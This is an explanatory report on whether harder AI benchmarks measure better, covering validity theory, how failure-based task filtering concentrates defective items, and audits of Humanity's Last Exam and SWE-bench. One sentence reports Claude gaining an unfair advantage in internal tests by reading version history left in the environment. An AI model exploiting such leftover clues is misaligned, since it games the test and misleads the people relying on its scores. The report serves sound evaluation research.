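# Is a harder AI benchmark a more accurate one?

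## What a benchmark score is meant to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faulty programs to repair. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments rely on them to judge what the model can do. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, someone builds a harder replacement, on which the same models do much worse. The makers often present the lower scores, or the wider gaps between models, as a sign that the new benchmark measures better. They are sometimes right, but scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

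### From an instruction to a score

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a hypothetical coding task in which the model has to fix a program that lets people log in when they leave the password field empty.

A coding task of this kind is usually a folder with four parts, which *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes in detail. The *instruction* is the text the model reads. The *environment* is a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that holds the program's files and the software it needs. The *reference solution* is the task author's own repair, which shows that the task can be done. The *tests* are short scripts that check the result. For the login task, one script would try an empty password and another a missing one, and the repaired program must refuse both. Most benchmark makers prevent the model from accessing these scripts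 while it works, which makes them *hidden tests*.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, which is software that passes it the instruction, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In one attempt, the model reads a file, changes a line, runs the program and checks the output, continuing until it signals that it is finished or the time runs out. The harness then adds the hidden tests and runs them on the state the model left behind. In *Meta-Task* (2026), a system that generates such tasks, the test script ends by writing a digit to a file, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The *grader* is whatever decides between the two. Here it is a script, but it can also be an answer key or a judge. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that the grader accepts, so a model that passes 62 of 100 tasks scores 62%.

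Careful benchmark makers test the grader before they test any model. *FACET* (2026), another task generator, runs the hidden tests once on the untouched environment, where the result must be 0, and once after the reference solution, where it must be 1. These are *control runs*, whose correct results are known in advance. They catch a grader that accepts everything or one that accepts nothing, but they do not show that the grader would accept a different repair that is just as good.

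The digit in the file shows only that these scripts ran without errors on these files in this container. The published claim is much wider, for instance that one model is better than another at fixing security faults, or at software engineering. The ability named in such a claim is the benchmark's *claimed capability*, which psychologists call the construct.

### Difficulty, reliability and validity

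*Difficulty* is how often a given group of models fails. *Reliability* is how far scores stay the same when someone repeats the measurement. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses "reliability" for all statistics on how consistent scores are. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the claimed capability.

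Any one of them can change while the others stay the same. Suppose a program repair benchmark has 100 tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, and a model passes 70. A new draw from the same pool would give a slightly different score. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is 4.6 percentage points.

Suppose the makers switch to longer programs with subtler faults, and the pass rate drops to 40%. The standard error becomes 4.9 points, almost what it was, and a failure still means that the model could not repair the program, so only the difficulty has changed. Suppose instead that they keep the original stock of tasks but draw just 10. The expected pass rate is still 70% and the work is still program repair, but the score is less reliable because the standard error is now 14.5 points, and two equally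 good models could easily score 20 points apart. Finally, suppose they replace the repairs with 100 multiple-choice questions about Python's grammar, and the model again answers 70 correctly. Difficulty and reliability are the same as before, but the score has lost most of its validity as a measure of program repair.

A score's consistency and accuracy are not fully separate, because a very noisy score cannot support much of a conclusion. But a consistent score can still be wrong, since a wrong answer key rejects the same correct answers on every run.

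Benchmark papers often examine neither property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so current practice may differ.

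### The case for harder tests

A benchmark cannot rank models that all score close to 100%. It also cannot measure progress, because a model twice as capable as its predecessor can only improve from 98% to 99%. This problem is called *saturation*, and it is a strong argument for harder tests.

In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the probability P of passing a task depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the information one task gives about that ability is P × (1 − P). This is greatest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is only about 0.01 for a task that an AI model passes 99% of the time. An evaluator would need about 25 of these easy tasks to learn as much about the AI model as from one task it has a 50% chance of passing.

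A benchmark can become worse at distinguishing between methods as the models under test get stronger. *SimGuide* (2026), a paper about planning agents that take account of a user's preferences, used a single benchmark to compare several ways of storing those preferences. The benchmark separated the methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B, a relatively weak model. It separated them in only three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because several methods had perfect scores on most tasks with those models.

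Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. They compared the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and found 29 saturated. The exact count depends on how the margins of error are calculated. Their index treats a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, which widens the margins. When they used the full n instead, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, but the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed.

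A test that has become too easy can hide improvements from people who build or buy AI systems. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 40% to above 80% in a single year. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain, so a large gain in capability produces a small gain in score. Many developers now report results on the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead. Anthropic also describes how Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by the model Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests asked for short pieces of code in one go, but the model had improved on longer, more complex work. The company saw the improvement only after it built more demanding tests.

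The argument holds, with two qualifications. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation on a valid benchmark can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation can also be addressed without harder tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares the records of models' work on tasks they got right, and in multi-step tasks those records can differ a good deal even when every model succeeds.

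A benchmark can also be too hard to rank models well. P × (1 − P) is as small at 1% as at 99%, so a benchmark that almost no model passes ranks models as badly as one that almost every model passes. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases where the top models bunch together well below the ceiling. The argument for harder tests is therefore an argument for tests whose difficulty suits the models.

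### What lower scores do not prove

That case shows that a benchmark needs some room below the maximum score to rank the best models. But anything that makes models fail creates that room, including a broken grader. Lower or more spread-out scores therefore don't show that the measurement improved, though people often infer that it did.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) come close to this inference in *A Matter of TASTE*. They built an automatic method for generating harder tasks and used it to extend τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original benchmark and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new tasks. They infer from such results that a model's high score on an older benchmark may only reflect that the benchmark is saturated, and that the model may not be good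 at solving tasks in general.

The new benchmark's tasks cover more than twice as many distinct combinations of tools, and each generated task was accepted only after a second agent had solved it. These are real arguments for the new benchmark, but the drop in scores adds little to them. Part of the extra difficulty comes from making the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and from planting decoys such as a fully booked flight on the desired route. An agent may fail because it handles vague customers badly or because the request is too vague for anyone, and the score would be the same in both cases. The solvability check only partly addresses this problem, because the checking agent received a shuffled and partly masked list of the required steps, which an ordinary agent does not get.

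A model can score far lower on a benchmark than its ability warrants. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so an exact match was impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. It is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness and how much from the repairs. If the faulty version had been released after the repaired one, its lower scores would have made it look like a harder successor.

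Gaps between models' scores can be just as misleading. Anthropic also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several tasks in its own benchmark that asked the model to reach a stated score, while the grader required it to *exceed* that score. The grader therefore created a gap by failing Claude models, which followed the instruction, and passing models that ignored the stated goal.

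### Irrelevant difficulty

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. He described two ways that meaning can go wrong: the scores can depend partly on something other than the construct the test is meant to measure, or the test can leave out part of that construct.

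He placed "construct-irrelevant difficulty" under the first heading. This report calls it *irrelevant difficulty*, meaning anything that makes a task harder without being part of the claimed capability. His example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers get low marks on material they know. Because the added difficulty affects only some test-takers, it can widen the gaps between them as well as lower the average.

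Printing a mathematics exam in tiny type would lower the average mark. It would also spread the marks out, because pupils with sharp eyes would pull ahead of the rest. The results would be reliable too, since much the same pupils would do badly if the school repeated the exam a week later. The exam would have improved by every sign that benchmark makers like to cite, but it would be a worse test of mathematics because the marks would depend partly on eyesight. Schools already act on this reasoning. NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025) includes large print among the adjustments meant to make conclusions about a pupil's skills more valid.

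What counts as irrelevant difficulty depends on what the test is meant to measure, and Messick called the question "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, a vague customer adds irrelevant difficulty to a test of whether an agent can operate a booking system, but relevant difficulty to a test of customer service. Benchmark makers therefore have to state which capability they claim to measure before anyone can tell which difficulty is relevant.

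Messick also described the reverse, irrelevant easiness, where stray clues let people succeed without the ability being tested. Anthropic saw this in some of its internal tests, when Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history earlier attempts had left in the environment. Removing such a clue lowers scores but improves the measurement, so a fall in scores is not evidence of a defect either.

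A test can cover too little of what it is meant to measure, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. An exam consisting only of long division gives little evidence of a student's ability in geometry, however hard the divisions are. Bean and colleagues point out that the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition also used as an AI benchmark, use numbers suited to work without a calculator, so results on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Making a benchmark harder does not fix this problem, and can make it worse if the makers fill the benchmark with one kind of task that models fail.

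Messick (1994) concluded in *Standards-Based Score Interpretation* that standard setters should make higher standards reflect greater complexity in the construct itself rather than irrelevant difficulty. In AI benchmarks, four causes of low scores make this distinction hard to maintain. Benchmark makers may select tasks because existing models failed them, and so collect faulty tasks along with hard ones. Hidden tests may enforce requirements that the instruction neither states nor lets a competent solver infer. Fragile environments may crash or run out of memory or time while a model is working correctly. Strict scoring may count an almost complete solution as a total failure.

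## Choosing tasks because models fail them

The usual way to build a hard benchmark is to collect candidate tasks, run strong AI models on them and keep the tasks the models fail. A program can do the filtering, so this takes little human effort. It also guarantees that the models used for filtering will have low scores when the benchmark is released.

However, models fail some tasks because the tasks are hard, and others because the answer key is wrong or lists only one of two defensible answers. A perfect solver would fail the second group too. A task is *defective* if a fault in its wording, key, grader or environment means that its result does not depend on correct work. A task without such faults is *sound*. A filter that keeps the tasks models fail will keep nearly all the defective tasks and only some of the sound ones.

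### How the filter concentrates errors

Suppose a benchmark's makers collect 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 100 are defective. The models fail 95% of the defective tasks and pass the rest by luck or by making the same mistake as the task's author. They fail 20% of the 900 sound tasks. If the makers keep only the tasks that the models fail, they keep 95 defective tasks and 180 sound ones. The defective share rises from 10% of the candidates to about 35% of the finished benchmark.

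Now suppose the makers test the same candidate tasks on better models, which fail only 5% of the sound tasks. The filter keeps 95 defective tasks and 45 sound ones, so 68% of the benchmark is defective, even though the candidates contain no more defective tasks than before.

In general, if d is the share of candidates that are defective, and the models fail a share F of the defective tasks and a share S of the sound ones, then the defective share of the benchmark is

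dF / (dF + (1 − d)S).

The filter multiplies the odds that a task is defective by F/S, which is 4.75 with the weaker models and 19 with the stronger ones. As models improve, S falls towards zero while F stays close to 1, so the filter selects more strongly for defective tasks.

These rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If many of the defective tasks are merely ambiguous, models will give the expected answer more often. With F at 50% instead of 95%, filtering with the weaker models would produce a benchmark that is 22% defective. Tasks can also be kept by chance. If a model solves a task four times out of five, a filter based on a single try has a one in five chance of keeping it as a hard task. Makers can avoid this by running each model several times or by requiring several models to fail. Both precautions lower S much more than F, so they also raise the share of defective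 tasks.

Defective tasks limit the scores that later models can reach. A model that solved every sound task would score about 67% on the benchmark of 275 tasks and about 36% on the benchmark of 140. A reader who trusted the smaller benchmark would conclude that the model could not do most of the work.

Expert review can bring the defective share down, but how far depends on what the experts do. Suppose reviewers read each question with the author's solution beside it, and reject 70% of the defective tasks and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Alternatively, the makers could keep a task only if an independent expert, who has not seen the solution, arrives at the author's answer. Suppose the expert does so on 60% of the sound tasks and 5% of the defective ones. The defective share of the benchmark would then be:

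| | No review | Reviewers read the solution | Independent expert solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail 20% of sound tasks | 35% | 15% | 4% |
| Models fail 5% of sound tasks | 68% | 41% | 15% |

Solving the tasks independently works far better, but it takes hours of expert time per task. It also discards 40% of the sound tasks, probably including the hardest.

### Earlier research on adversarial test sets

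Language researchers were building tests from model failures well before the current benchmarks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined two common methods. In one, researchers filter the easy examples out of an existing dataset. In the other, people write new examples while a model tries to answer them, and researchers build a harder dataset from the ones it gets wrong. The model whose failures they use is called the *adversary*.

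The filtering experiments used an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite, with 18 different adversary models. The stronger the adversary, the lower the other models scored on the remaining examples. Smaller experiments used two datasets that people had written to fool a model: ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, and AdversarialQA, a reading comprehension test. Stronger adversaries again lowered every model's scores, but the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

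That handicap can be large. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 sound tasks, and B fails half of the 200 tasks that A fails. A benchmark made of A's 200 failures gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 50%, although the two are equally good. If the makers had used B as the adversary, the scores would be reversed.

Benchmark makers can reduce this unfairness by using a panel of models from several companies, which spreads the disadvantage across developers. But a panel doesn't filter out defective tasks, because every model on it fails a task with a wrong answer key. Phang and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness between models. The effect of wrong keys became much clearer after 2025, when several groups audited a benchmark built with such a panel.

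### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it because the best models were scoring above 90% on older exams. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The fullest description is *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), an article in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium.

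Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and they made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Their system first tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more models if the question had no image. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

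Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Human reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew a public set and a private one. If 5% of the attempts had been defective, and the models had failed 95% of those, about 3,300 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 26%, would have been defective. (This assumes every attempt was a separate question, which may not be true.) The prizes may have made the problem worse, because an honest mistake in the answer key let a contributor get past the models without finding a difficult question.

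The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The organisers expected them to judge whether each question met the guidelines, but not to verify the full accuracy of its solution. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts spent only a few minutes on each question. This level of review is closer to the middle column of the table above than to the right-hand one.

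The *Nature* article includes a chart comparing scores on HLE with scores on three older benchmarks. Its caption describes the low HLE scores as "demonstrating its effectiveness for measuring advanced, closed-ended, academic capabilities". But the four models in the chart are the same four used to screen every question, so they would have scored close to zero on any set of questions chosen this way, even if all 2,500 answers in the key were wrong. Elsewhere, the article more carefully describes the low scores as "partially by design" and says that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

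The four models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark, which the makers attribute to randomness in the models' answers and lucky guesses. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the screening, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. That is only slightly higher than o1's 8.0% on the full set, so these scores don't show the handicap that Phang and colleagues described. One likely reason is that a model would usually fail a question that four to six others of the same generation had failed.

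### What the audits found

Before release, the makers carried out two audits of 200 questions each, recruiting students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused trouble, such as those relying on rounded numbers. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. They also offered a bounty through Scale AI for reports of serious errors. In April 2025 they finalized the set at 2,500 questions, after removing the errors found through the bounty and the questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that models scored about the same as before.

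In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific work, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. An agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts helped with the assessment. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to how the exam's makers selected questions.

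The makers replied in the *Nature* article that their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the official answer was right. The makers added that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so an auditor who looks for independent proof of that answer is applying the wrong test. They also noted that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can rarely confirm in the literature.

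The reply is convincing on the need for several reviewers, which probably explains part of the difference between 30% and 18%. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker. If nobody outside one laboratory can confirm an answer, nobody can tell whether a model that gives a different answer is right or wrong. Even by the makers' own figures, almost one in five of these questions was still in dispute after the screening, the reviews, the two audits and the bounty.

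*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, sorted all 2,500 of the benchmark's questions into three groups. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the author's reasoning separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because the evidence or expertise to settle them was missing.

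The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is defective, because many of the revisions corrected only the author's reasoning, which the grader never uses. Judging from the scores, about a quarter of the questions without images had a change to the wording or the answer. On the revised version, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the questions without images, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on just those whose wording or answer had changed. The first gain is 26% as large as the second, and the ratio is between 24% and 29% for all seven models in the results table.

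Some of the errors were clear. One question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key located the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. Other corrections are open to argument. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the target would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is right in theory, but an engineer might still defend the original.

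The results also fit the explanation that the filter let in easy questions with wrong answer keys. After the repairs, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest of them, scored 43% on the changed questions and 29% overall. If the changed questions had been as hard as the others, correcting them should only have raised the scores to the average. It seems that the original panel failed many of the changed questions only because the key was wrong.

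Another possible explanation is that the experts who made the final decisions were influenced by answers from AI models, which the repair teams could see. If the experts relied on those answers in doubtful cases, the new keys would match the models' usual answers, and scores would rise whether or not the keys were better. Alibaba, whose staff carried out the audit, also makes the Qwen models, but there is no sign that it favoured them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did. The repairs also left the ranking of the seven models unchanged, except for breaking a tie for fourth place. The errors had lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so HLE was more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much each could do.

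Physicists have checked a smaller sample more closely. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well AI models detect errors in reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 99 HLE physics questions that had no images, asked for an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. They found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible, and reported them to the organisers. Yeadon had contributed to HLE himself, so the check did not come from a rival. The sample is small, which gives the error rate a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and it is weak evidence about physics questions that rest on recall.

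Some questions also had more than one good answer. One used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver had to assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

The audits measured different things, so their figures do not combine into one error rate. The estimates range from around 15% to about 30%, with the highest for chemistry and biology. The audits do not show how much of the error came from the filter. Measuring that would require also auditing a sample of the questions that the models answered correctly, to see whether fewer of them had wrong answer keys.

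### Where the scores stand

In the original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was fast, but slightly slower than that. GPT-5 reached 25.3%. A Scale AI table reproduced in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.2% as of 1 May 2026.

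This rise is good evidence that HLE contains many sound, difficult questions, because models cannot improve much on questions with wrong answer keys unless they memorise those answers. Memorisation is possible, since the questions have been public since early 2025. HLE's makers keep a private set of questions partly to detect it.

Defective questions matter more now than they did at launch. When every model scored below 10%, a few hundred wrong answer keys made little difference to the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview now fails about 54% of the questions. Suppose it passes 20% of the defective ones in their original form, which is about what the best model managed in HLE-Verified. Defective questions would then account for 23% of its failures if they make up 15.4% of the benchmark, and 37% if they make up a quarter.

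HLE's makers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will correct and extend over time, and Wikipedia reports that it has launched. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had checked. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, now lists the original HLE among the legacy evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology. Its current index uses a test called HLE-Diamond.

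### Obscure questions and hard ones

A question can have a correct answer key, be too hard for every model and still measure the wrong thing. One of HLE's published questions is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is about which class of networks makes a certain random process always settle into a uniform distribution. Someone who knows basic probability theory can work out the answer to the network question, but a solver can only know the number of tendons by having dissected the bird or read a paper by someone who did.

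The hummingbird question is obscure, while the network question is hard. Both can belong in a valid benchmark, depending on which capability the benchmark is meant to measure. A rare fact is fair to ask for in a test of wide expert knowledge, but obscurity adds irrelevant difficulty to a test of reasoning, because a model could reason perfectly and still not know about the bone.

HLE tests both recall and reasoning. Its guidelines allow questions on "precise historical details, trivia and local customs", while the *Nature* article also stresses mathematics problems that test deep reasoning. A single score combines the two, but readers often take it as a measure of reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues started with 144 text-only physics questions from HLE that asked for an exact answer, and removed 45 because they did not require reasoning in several steps. Some of those 45 asked only for recall,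 such as the exponents in the formulas of little-known theories.

Choosing questions because models fail them also makes a test of knowledge hard to interpret. Suppose a field consists of 10,000 facts and a model knows 9,500 of them. On a benchmark made from the other 500, it scores zero. If its successor knows the same 9,500 facts and half of the remaining 500, it scores 50%, although knowledge of the field has grown only from 95% to 97.5%. To measure breadth of knowledge, benchmark makers need to draw facts from the whole field, including the ones that models already know.

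Obscure questions are also harder to check, since few people know the answer and the answer key may rest on a single paper. Some are closer to riddles. In the discussion thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that contributors had optimised for "gotchas" instead of deep questions. The example was a question that asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. A chemist who answered "radon" would have missed the trick without showing ignorance of any chemistry that matters.

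Benchmark makers can avoid many of these problems if they define difficulty without reference to current models. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) describes how reviewers judge submissions to Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Reviewers start by asking whether the task would be hard for a human expert. This standard is imperfect, because an agent can search in seconds a million lines of logs that would take a person days, but can get stuck in an interactive program that people find simple. Reviewers therefore test tasks on models as well, but Bercovich advises them to read the records of failed attempts to see whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair.

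He distinguishes conceptual difficulty, such as finding the right approach, from what he calls clerical difficulty. An agent that extracts the correct amounts from a stack of invoices but writes a dollar sign where the grader expects a plain number has made a clerical error. A filter based only on passes and failures would keep that task, and the task would look as hard as one that no agent knew how to begin. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also chose questions based on models' failures, but required the questions to be easy for people. That makes wrong answer keys easier to spot, since a reviewer needs no specialist training to check how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

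## Hidden tests that check for unstated requirements

The main fault in question-and-answer benchmarks is a wrong answer key. In software engineering benchmarks, a grader can correctly accept its author's solution but reject other working solutions, because it checks details that the instruction never gave and a competent solver could not infer. These *unstated requirements* make a benchmark look hard, but part of the difficulty comes from having to guess what another programmer chose.

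### How a project's tests become a grader

Open-source projects keep public lists of *issues*, which are bug reports and requests from users. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed code change that other developers discuss before accepting. The pull request usually includes new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses these issues and pull requests to create benchmark tasks. Each task gives the model the text of an issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with the code as it was before the repair. The benchmark then runs the new tests, plus older ones that check whether the model's change broke anything else.

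A developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. Nobody was going to submit a different version, so the tests could safely rely on details of that change. The project's developers also settled many details in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting and, after some discussion, agreed on the wording of a warning that includes the version in which the setting will disappear. The hidden test requires that exact wording, so a model fails if it makes the setting work, or if it retires the setting but words the warning differently.

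OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers judging each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, but it dropped a task if even one of the three reviewers objected, so these figures probably overstate the problem. The 500 tasks OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Part of that rise came from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks that developers expected to take equally long, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

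### How tests and instructions can disagree

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, a method for checking coding benchmarks, compare three sets of behaviour. Let T be the behaviour that the tests check, P the behaviour that the task requires, and G the behaviour of the reference solution. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G.

The tests should check only what the task requires, and the reference solution should do everything required. The reference solution usually also does things the task doesn't require, because every programmer makes incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message. A test that checks one of these choices rejects correct solutions that made a different choice. Running the reference solution as a control doesn't reveal the fault, because the reference solution passes the test.

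The clearest case is an over-strict test, which accepts only one implementation. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of code. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type annotations, which note what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions that name. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error.

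Other tests check for features that the task description leaves out. A pull request for SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark task includes the text of only one issue, about a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue described but failed on the other two.

An instruction can also contradict the hidden tests. A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, asks for code that turns table-of-contents entries into text. The examples in the instruction begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that a model following the instruction exactly will fail.

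Tests can also check too little, which raises scores instead of lowering them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

Tests that let wrong solutions pass seem to be common. Yao and colleagues had an AI agent write more tests for each of 4,487 attempts that five coding benchmarks had accepted. They kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent removed any that checked for something the instruction didn't require. At least one of the remaining tests failed for 1,545 of the attempts (34.4%). Rejecting those attempts would lower the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

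That result depends partly on judgement, because Yao and colleagues also count requirements that follow implicitly from the instruction and the project's documentation. In one task, the reference solution could write to files with a colon in their names, but many attempts could not. Because the instruction was unclear, Yao and colleagues attributed the failure to the instruction and accepted the attempts, though another auditor might have failed them.

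### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

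The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict. Another 18.8% tested for features the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screening.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so some of them may be faulty too.

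An earlier check by Epoch AI, a research institute, produced a lower figure. Epoch found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be both invalid and unsolved. The two checks covered different tasks, and OpenAI used more reviewers, which gave it more chances to notice a fault. Both found that a large share of the hardest-looking tasks were defective, which is to be expected when tasks are chosen because models fail them.

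OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, with 731 public tasks from 11 projects. The tasks require longer changes than those in the older benchmark. People also added a list of requirements and the names of new functions to each issue, which should have prevented many of the faults above. When Scale AI introduced the benchmark, it wrote that top models scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and then promised "a more accurate measure of an agent's true problem-solving capabilities".

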